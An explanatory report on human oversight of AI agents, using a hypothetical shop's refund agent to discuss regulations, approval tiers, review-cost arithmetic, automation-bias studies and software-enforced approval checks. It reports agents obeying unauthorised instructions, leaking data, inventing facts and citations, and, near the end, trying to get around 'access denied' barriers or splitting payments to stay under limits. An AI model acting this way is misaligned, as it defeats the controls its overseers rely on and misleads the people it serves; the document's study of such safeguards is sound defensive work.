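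On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies published a broader policy opinion on AI agents, which covers technical standards, industry and security as well as control. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinion calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed what they authorised.

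In the shop, that could mean that only the manager sets the returns policy, and that the agent asks before it pays $180 but pays $64 by itself. These rights belong to the agent's user, who here is most naturally the shop. The customer whose refund the agent refuses doesn't obviously get a say.

The Chinese opinion also sorts agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which applications to permit and can use measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinion relies mainly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

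The opinion does not have the force of law, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster lists it under "Laws and Regulations" but describes it as a policy framework. The six agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework for agentic AI also lack the force of law. Hogan Lovells adds that the agencies' guidance may still become an early baseline for security in practice. If it does, a company that ignored it might have trouble explaining why after an incident.

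| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the shop gives the agent a high-risk use such as credit assessment |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Binding now | Possibly, when it refuses a refund |
| Draft EU guidelines on high-risk systems | Advice, not yet final | They help the shop check that its use is not high-risk |
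| Guidance from the six cyber agencies | Advice | Yes, if the shop chooses to follow it |
| China's opinion on agents | Policy without the force of law | Only as a sign of what Chinese regulators may expect |

### Can people do what the rules ask?

All these texts rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. In the research it reviews, people follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and struggle to tell them apart. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help.

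Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. A government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because someone is supposedly there to correct it. If the algorithm hurts somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

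The AI Act partly addresses the criticism that human oversight legitimises bad systems. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, and under the draft guidelines, having a human reviewer does not give a system a lighter classification. This weakens the incentive to add a person for show, but it doesn't make that person better at finding errors. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies divide power because they don't fully trust those who hold it.

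Customers can also help reviewers find errors. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the courier recorded a delivery, and the customer replies that the photo shows a neighbour's door. An employee who reads that message has information the agent lacked and a specific claim to check, which is an easier task than finding one bad refusal among hundreds. The GDPR's right to contest a decision works this way, though it only helps customers who complain. Green's evidence also comes from government algorithms, many of which predict what a person will do, and employees may do better at checking a refund against a receipt and a written policy. His demand for evidence still seems right to me for any deployer. A shop that relies on its reviewers should find out how often they catch a wrong decision.

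Agents make the problem harder. A rule that keeps a person in the loop assumes that the person can examine a distinct decision before it takes effect, and a rule that keeps a person on the loop assumes that the person can follow events and step in quickly enough. If Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right that agents outpace their reviewers and make users passive, neither assumption is safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, create further agents and pass work along chains that operators can't always see. In one of their examples, several agents handle a payment together and the result is wrong, but the logs are so fragmented that it is hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. An employee who approved that payment would have been in the loop but would have had no real chance of spotting the mistake.

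Article 14 can accommodate part of this objection because it doesn't require a person to approve each action. For a highly autonomous system, a provider could rely more on limits set in advance and a dependable way to stop it. But overseers must still be able to understand the system well enough to monitor it, which may be hard with a group of agents whose full plan isn't written down.

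## Deciding which steps need a person

No law specifies which of the refund agent's tool calls should wait for an employee. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 mostly leaves that choice to providers and deployers. The shop therefore has to draw up its own list, which should cover everything the agent could do with its tools and access, including actions nobody wants, because an agent that can look up one order may also be able to export the whole customer database.

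Each action then gets one of four treatments: the agent runs it freely, runs it and logs it for someone to check later, asks a person first, or never does it. The choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people or records it would reach and how sensitive the data is. For the shop, a first version might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
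|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | Nothing changes, and the policy is public | Run freely |
| Look up a customer's order | Nothing changes, but the record holds a home address | Run and log |
| Refund $64 | The shop loses a small sum | Run and log |
| Refund $180 | The shop loses a larger sum | Ask first |
| Refuse a refund | A customer may lose money the shop owes them | Ask first |
| Rewrite the size chart | Every visitor sees the error, though it is easy to correct | Ask first |
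| Send the customer list outside the shop | Thousands of people lose their privacy for good | Never allow |

### Sorting the actions

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, uses leaked login details to distinguish severity from reach, which are easy to confuse. Sending the details to a thousand people instead of one increases the scale of the leak but doesn't change what leaked. In the shop, a wrong measurement does little harm in one email but much more in the size chart, where more customers see it.

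Reversibility takes more care to judge, because an undo button is weak evidence that an action can be fully reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A $64 refund is not fully restorable, even with a perfect payment log, because the customer has the money.

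Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then added to a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit, but it also erased the second writer's addition in all four test files.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and suggest a treatment for each. An agent may take a restorable action and report it afterwards. If a further step can put things right at a known, limited cost, the agent should ask first or stay within a budget approved in advance. The shop's $100 limit works like such a budget, except that the shop accepts the loss instead of recovering it.

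They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. These labels are judgements, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the original label and 67 were higher. A shop that fills in its table once, in a hurry, may well underrate some actions, so a second person should check it.

An action's risk can also depend on what came before it. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read customer records could leak them by including them in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 18 of those actions. Also requiring approval before possible leaks, once the agent had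 read data, would have paused all 29, with only nine more approval prompts across 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 additional pauses came from treating web visits as possible leaks. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

The agent itself shouldn't assign the treatments. The six cyber agencies advise against it, and *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) supports their advice with tests of 16 models, in which agents were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. They followed instructions from people with no authority to give them in about 46% of runs when the action was reversible, and in about 45% when it moved money or sent a password.

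Software can apply the finished table in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the forbidden actions first, then the permitted ones, and sending the rest to a person. It warns that very broad categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an option between logging an action and asking for approval, in which a person has perhaps 30 seconds to veto the action. This could suit the shop during the day but not at night.

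### Singapore's four triggers

IMDA's framework for agentic AI gives the fullest official account of where to put approvals. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and impact of a mistake. The impact is greater if the agent can access sensitive data or change records. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complicated, the agent chooses its own steps, or it is exposed to untrusted websites.

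IMDA then lists four kinds of situation in which organisations might require a person's approval:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the organisation liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Outlier behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
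- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Outlier behaviour can't go in the shop's table, because the same action may be normal one day and strange the next. A $64 refund is routine, but a customer's sixth in a week is unusual. Software has to detect such patterns and hold the payment. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

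When users can set their own limits, people with different tolerances for risk can use the same system. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, allows looser settings for a prototype with no live passwords than for a project connected to production systems.

IMDA is unlikely to want a checkpoint for every refund the shop pays and every email it sends, although a literal reading of the irreversible category would cover them all. It says only that checkpoints "can include" these cases, and elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, but it doesn't say how to set that amount. The guidance may change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing its frameworks for agentic AI.

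In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates business software, used a complete set of tiers when it replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before the replacement, it scored every type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these requests every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

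The top tier is sensible, but the placement of password resets is questionable. Dayos counts them as fully reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access and credentials as hard to recover from and would ask a person each time. If an impostor requests the reset, the impostor is also the "user" who confirms it. Changing the password back does not undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime, and an audit two weeks later would be too late to prevent it. The case study reports annual licence savings of $121,000 but no error rate, so it doesn't show whether an impostor has ever obtained a reset this way.

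### A test for whether a review pays

For actions whose harm has a price, simple arithmetic can set the limit. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops) and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review removes the share d of that loss, so it pays when

p × L × d > c.

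Suppose the shop opens a European branch where one refund in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%) and each review costs €0.50 in employee time. These figures are invented.

| Refund (L) | Catch rate (d) | Gain from a review (p × L × d) | Cost (c) | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 0.8 | €0.16 | €0.50 | No |
| €500 | 0.8 | €2.00 | €0.50 | Yes |
| €500 | 0.136 | €0.34 | €0.50 | No |

With a catch rate of 0.8, reviews start to save more than they cost at €125, which would be a reasonable approval limit. With a catch rate of 0.136, which researchers have measured for people supervising an agent, the limit would rise to about €735. A €500 refund would then fall below the limit but still carry an expected loss of €2.50, so the shop needs a better review or another control.

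The test extends a standard model from decision theory, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. The standard model assumes that reviewers catch every fault, so a review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption and subtracts the errors that remain after a review. If reviewers catch the share d of faults and add no errors of their own, its condition reduces to the test above.

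Finding the figures is harder. If a shop checks 100 refunds and finds no errors, p could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence, by the formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. At 3%, reviewing even a €40 refund would gain €0.96 and be worth the money. The shop would need about 600 checks without an error to show that p is below 0.5%, and more if many of the refunds were similar. To estimate d, it can follow *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and plant known errors among the approval requests.

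Reviewing one task delays others, so *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a charge for their waiting time to the cost of a review. This charge rises as reviewers get busier. If a queue after Christmas pushed c up to €2.50, the limit would rise from €125 to €625. The shop might prefer to hire temporary staff, because otherwise its agent would pay much larger sums unsupervised during its busiest weeks for refunds.

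*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when reviewers can't check every case that deserves it, they should take those with the largest expected saving, which aren't always those with the largest amounts. Reviewing a €200 claim from a new account with a 5% chance of fraud has an expected saving of €8, four times as much as reviewing the ordinary €500 refund.

### What the test leaves out

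The test treats refund errors as independent, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. If the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy, it may pay a thousand wrong refunds of €40 each and cost the shop €40,000, although no single refund was worth reviewing. A reviewer who relies on the same misleading courier record as the agent will miss the same errors, so review catches the smallest share of errors in the cases where they are most common.

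*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how the spread of errors affects the share of actions worth reviewing. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from each exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If unreviewed errors lead to more errors, some actions are worth reviewing even when the expected harm from each is below the review cost. In the model, the best share to review is about a fifth when that harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all when it is 80% of the cost. The exact shares depend on assumed values, but the reasoning supports checking a sample of small refunds.

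An attacker who discovers the €125 limit can create a similar problem by submitting fifty claims of €120, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer before each run of the payroll agent, and the system blocks anything above it.

A reviewer can also refuse an action that was correct. Suppose reviewers turn down 3% of valid €500 claims and each mistake costs €60 in complaints and lost business. That cuts the €2 gain by about €1.80, and the review no longer covers its cost. In the environmental case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, passing cases to a reviewer improved overall accuracy only if the reviewer was correct about 93% of the time.

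The sum also counts only the losses that its user enters. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, so a shop that counts only its own costs would never review a refusal. Including the customer's loss helps, but someone who may have a legal right to the money should be able to have a person decide, even if the refund is only €15. X0PA, a recruitment software company, applies this principle to hiring. According to IMDA, X0PA's agents score and rank candidates, while recruiters and hiring managers keep control of shortlisting and the final choice.

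IMDA holds that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. According to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), Singapore similarly advises consumers that they remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be legally liable.

The manager who set the €125 limit can answer for the refunds below it without approving each one, provided the manager can see the results and change the limit. Holding the manager responsible is also fairer than blaming an employee who approved one bad request among hundreds, which was one of Green's worries about human oversight. But an action that commits the shop to something new, such as signing a contract with a courier, should wait for someone with the authority to make that commitment, even if the expected loss is small.

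### When to forbid an action

No one can put a credible price on exposing thousands of home addresses, or on losing a shop's only copy of its sales records, which the shop might not survive. An agent's good record elsewhere doesn't make up for losses like these. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that a system can have a better average score and still be worse on the measure that matters most, so it sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical type of error.

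Asking a person first may not be enough for these actions. Even with a catch rate of 0.8, one harmful request in five gets through. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection is not a sufficient control when harm is irreversible and greater than an organisation is willing to bear. Either the agent must not have permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process outside the agent with its own authorisation.

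The shop may also need to ban an action because nobody could review it in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs. If the available time is shorter, human approval isn't possible, and the organisation must either let the system act alone or not automate the action. The shop can let the system act if the possible loss is small and limited, but it should keep the action away from the agent if a mistake would be ruinous.

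Banning an agent from a step should mean removing its access, because the agent may ignore an instruction. IMDA recommends access controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to call. AsiaOne describes similar advice for consumers not to connect a personal agent to their banking, government or healthcare accounts at all.

When an agent is banned from a task, people have to do that work themselves. Dayos's engineers still handle the top tenth of requests, and the company plans to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. The choice is easier for the refund shop. Its agent never needs to send out the customer list to pay a refund, so the shop can remove that permission without giving anyone more work.

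## Reviewing generated content before it is used

Generative AI leaves any action to a person, so oversight depends on whoever decides to use the output. The shop should know who that is. If "the team" is responsible for checking drafted replies, each employee can assume a colleague has read them.

The reviewer needs to know the subject and have no incentive to approve drafts without checking them properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend not assigning reviews to anyone who gains by approving the output, and dropping targets that reward volume.

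### Checking a draft

Suppose a customer complains about a late jacket and the tool drafts this reply: "Your jacket arrived on 3 May, so you are within our thirty-day limit. We have refunded your $64, and the courier will compensate you for the delay." Before judging the wording, the employee should list the claims that must be true for the shop to send it, which here are the delivery date, the time limit, the refund and the courier's promise.

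The employee then checks each claim outside the tool, using the order record for the date and the returns policy for the limit. The tool can't issue refunds, so the sentence about the refund is false until the employee issues it. The model may have made up the compensation, which the employee can confirm only in the courier's terms. Asking the model whether it is sure just produces more text to check. If a draft cites a source, the employee has to open it and confirm that it supports the claim. It also helps to reread the customer's message at the end, since an accurate reply can still ignore part of the complaint.

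Some evidence supports starting with the task rather than the draft. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it least took care to understand the task, while those who relied on it most tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs.

Code needs a different check because a reviewer can run it. Suppose the shop asks for a script that decides whether a return is in time. If the script counts thirty days from the order instead of the delivery, it will still run without an error message. An employee can catch the mistake by testing it with a jacket ordered forty days ago and delivered twenty days ago, which the script should accept. A person should work out the expected answers, since a model that misread the policy may repeat the mistake in its tests. Mitchell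 and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. Because running code is already an action, the first run should take place in a sandbox with copied data.

The employee compares a generated product picture with the product. If the picture shows a hood and the jacket has none, customers will send the jacket back.

An approval record can be a short note of who approved which version, when, what they checked and what they could not confirm. It should include the exact text so that people can tell later whether anyone changed it after the check.

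Whether to read everything depends on how much harm an error could do, as with the refunds in the previous section. The shop should read every reply that refuses or promises money, and every description that calls a product flame-resistant or safe for babies. For ordinary descriptions a sample may be enough, though it can miss many errors. If 20 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong and an employee checks 100 at random, the check will find about two errors and leave about eighteen on the website. A sample mainly measures quality, but it also shows what kind of error to search for in the rest.

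### Why fluent text is hard to check

People who are unsure of a fact often write vaguely or leave a gap, and readers learn to notice this. But a model can write as fluently about a courier policy it has made up as about an order whose details it was given. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

Some models also answer when they should decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures both a model's factual knowledge and whether it declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. The rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

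The rates differ widely between leading models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The guess rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and has a guess rate g, it answers (1 − a) × g of all questions wrongly. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a guess rate of 59% gives about six wrong answers per hundred questions. Another that answers 40% correctly and has a guess rate of 11% gives about seven.

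The test also asks for facts from memory, while the shop's tool has the order and the policy in its prompt. Web search can help too, although Artificial Analysis points out that a model has to identify what to search for. So the shop can't use the rates to work out how many of its drafts contain errors. The rates do give a reviewer a reason to distrust statements that appear nowhere in the material the model received, such as the courier's compensation. With a model that guesses half the time, those statements are the first to check, because confident wording is no evidence that the model had any basis for them.

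### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether they were right.

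| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot answered correctly, so many participants would have been wrong without help. This makes the differences between the rows more informative than the high figures. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, even though people opened one only about a quarter of the time. However, these links were real and mostly accurate, so the study provides little evidence about invented ones.

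Some of the explanations were contradictory. One put more than two thirds of the continent's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction, so reviewers can benefit from checking the arithmetic in a draft.

Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors when they saw only its answer and 47.5% when they also saw model-written explanations, which still left more than half uncorrected. Explanations probably helped more here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the reasoning, whereas a fact such as Brazil's population has to be looked up.

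Many reviewers hope that forming their own view first will protect them from being misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer thirty questions on science, logic and probability and state how confident they were. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21%. When they weren't told the correct answers, the assistant that gave bad advice persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that gave good advice 38%. The researchers don't treat this last difference as real.

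Answering first didn't make these people immune, but because everyone in the study did so, it can't show how they would have done otherwise. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) did vary the order, with 70 clinicians. Their diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with conventional resources alone. For accountants, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until they have recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence, but warns that this could also make them hold on to a wrong first estimate.

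A stronger version keeps the person's judgement separate throughout. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. People who received advice were poor at telling good advice from bad, and overall they relied on it too little. The method doesn't suit a whole letter, which has no single correct version. But before opening the draft, an employee could decide whether the customer should get a refund, then pass the case to a colleague if the draft gives a different decision.

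An AI answer can also stop people admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, and chose the questions and the model so that the advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, AI advice raised their average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Gaining or losing ten cents per answer made people somewhat more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

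A review form with only "approve" and "reject" makes this worse. A third option, "could not confirm", at least lets the employee stop the courier's promise without proving it false, though the experiments suggest that people will use it less than they should.

Training doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Doctors who received AI recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations.

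Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors took a similar test. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied 214 people who used AI to write, and found that a prompt to examine the assumptions in the AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding mental effort.

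None of these studies tested the full procedure above, and some forbade the outside searches that its main step requires. They measured how well people judge an answer by reading it, and people did poorly enough that a shop shouldn't count reading alone as a check.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are responsible for checking the citations in documents they file in court. In April 2026, a Texas appeals judge repeated that lawyers must verify research done with AI. One court rule quoted in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

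Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025. Vaquill, a vendor that analysed the database, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The total therefore tripled in under ten months.

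The figure isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It also includes many people who had no lawyer and a few cases where AI use was only alleged.

Courts often only warn people who don't have a lawyer, and tend to treat lawyers more harshly. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, a lawyer's filing to the Supreme Court of Alabama contained five invented cases and three false quotations. The court imposed costs of $17,200, prohibited certain filings and referred the lawyer to the bar. In another case, a federal court in Maine struck out the brief and required the firm to adopt procedures and certify them.

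A second reader doesn't always help. For *Payne v. State*, decided by the Supreme Court of Georgia in May 2026, the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as parties using AI. The court threw out the trial court's order and suspended someone from appearing before it for six months. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

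Specialist software hasn't removed the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Newer tools may do better, but Charlotin's list for April 2026 still includes filings prepared with LexisNexis products and with CoCounsel, which lawyers use for research.

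The failure is striking because anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists. Charlotin also records false quotations and misrepresented cases, which a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists would miss. These take longer to catch because the reviewer has to look for the quoted words and read enough of the judgment to see what it decided.

### Text that needs no AI label in the EU

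EU law gives some publishers a reason to review AI text properly. Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, so the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect it. Fines for breaching it can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

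The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the person has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

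Whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for publication, and the public should be able to easily find out who they are and how to contact them. An early draft of the EU's voluntary code on labelling also asked deployers to record who reviewed the content and when it was approved, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

The refund shop will rarely need the exemption. A reply to one customer isn't published, and ordinary product descriptions fall outside the rule. The guidelines don't exclude descriptions that make claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability, so a page saying that the shop's jackets cut plastic waste might need either a label or a real review.

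The exemption also covers only text. If the shop advertised the jacket with a realistic AI picture of a celebrity wearing it, the shop would have to disclose that the picture was artificial, even if an employee had checked it carefully.

### When nobody reads the draft

All of this depends on someone reading the output while they can still stop it. Companies can lose this review without buying an agent. The shop might add a timer that sends any draft left untouched for an hour, or a button that sends fifty drafts at once. A script might copy new descriptions straight to the website. With sampling, every description outside the sample is already published unread.

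The European Commission says that providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI when the system communicates with them directly in a genuine two-way exchange, but not when a human intermediary does the communicating. A tool that drafts replies for an employee is outside this duty, but may fall within it if it starts answering customers by itself.

Once the system can send drafts that no employee has read, "send a reply" belongs in the shop's table of actions alongside "refund $64". The shop might let the system send and log delivery dates copied from the order record, but hold replies that contain promises until an employee has read them, as it already does with refusals.

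## Permissions and approvals for an agent with a bounded task

A table of actions has no effect until software enforces it. When the refund agent tries to pay $180, a program has to check the amount, hold the payment, find an employee to review it, and pay only if the employee agrees. A mistake in any of these steps can make the approval worthless.

### One supervised tool call

Suppose a customer complains that the zip on a $180 coat is broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and produces a tool call to refund $180 on order 20931, but no money has moved yet.

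The shop's program checks the call against the rules before passing it to the payment system. If the rules forbid the call, the program returns an error message to the model, and if they allow it, the program makes the payment. Refunds above $100 need an employee's approval, so the program pauses the run for these.

To pause safely, the program saves the conversation, the exact tool call and the rule that stopped it, so that the run can continue hours later. An agent that works through a web browser also needs its browser session and login, which OpenAI notes in its instructions for developers are not restored by continuing the model's conversation. If the refund agent was using the payment provider's website, it might be logged out and the form empty by the time the approval came after lunch.

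The request then has to reach the right person. Cheng and Cheng propose a separate approval service that all of a company's agents share, so that developers don't have to write approval rules into each agent. The service works out who is responsible for a request and how to contact them, perhaps by chat message if the matter is urgent and by email if not. The agent's program can check back for the decision or give the service an address to send it to. Checking back is less efficient, but it works even on a computer that outside systems can't reach. But if the shared service fails, every agent that relies on it has to wait.

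If the employee approves, the program should execute the call it saved, because the model could give a different amount if asked to produce the call again. The program should also recheck the order, since a colleague may have paid the customer in the meantime, and accept each approval only once, so that a double click doesn't pay $360. The program then adds the payment system's confirmation to the prompt, and the model continues.

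If the employee refuses, the model needs a record of what did and didn't happen. Suppose the agent requested two actions together, the refund and an email announcing it. OpenAI tells developers to stop such a batch before the first action that needs confirmation and, before the model continues, to report which actions ran. Otherwise the customer might get an email about a payment the employee had just refused.

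Finally, the program logs who decided, when, and what was on their screen. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend also logging the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results. They add that logs need protection because the customer data in them makes them a target for attackers.

### Why the rule sits outside the model

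A simpler option is to write "ask before any refund above $100" in the agent's instructions, but the model may not obey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. It didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

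These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But a check in the payment software stops every refund above $100, whatever led the model to request it, unless the check itself has a bug. For example, a customer might falsely write that the manager has already approved a $180 refund, and the model might believe it. The check would still block the refund because it only compares the amount with the limit.

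An outside rule can still be too narrow. In another OpenAI test, agents ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these barriers were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Still, a refund agent that can't pay $180 might pay $90 twice or issue $180 in store credit. The shop's limit should therefore apply to the total for each order and cover every tool that gives a customer something of value.

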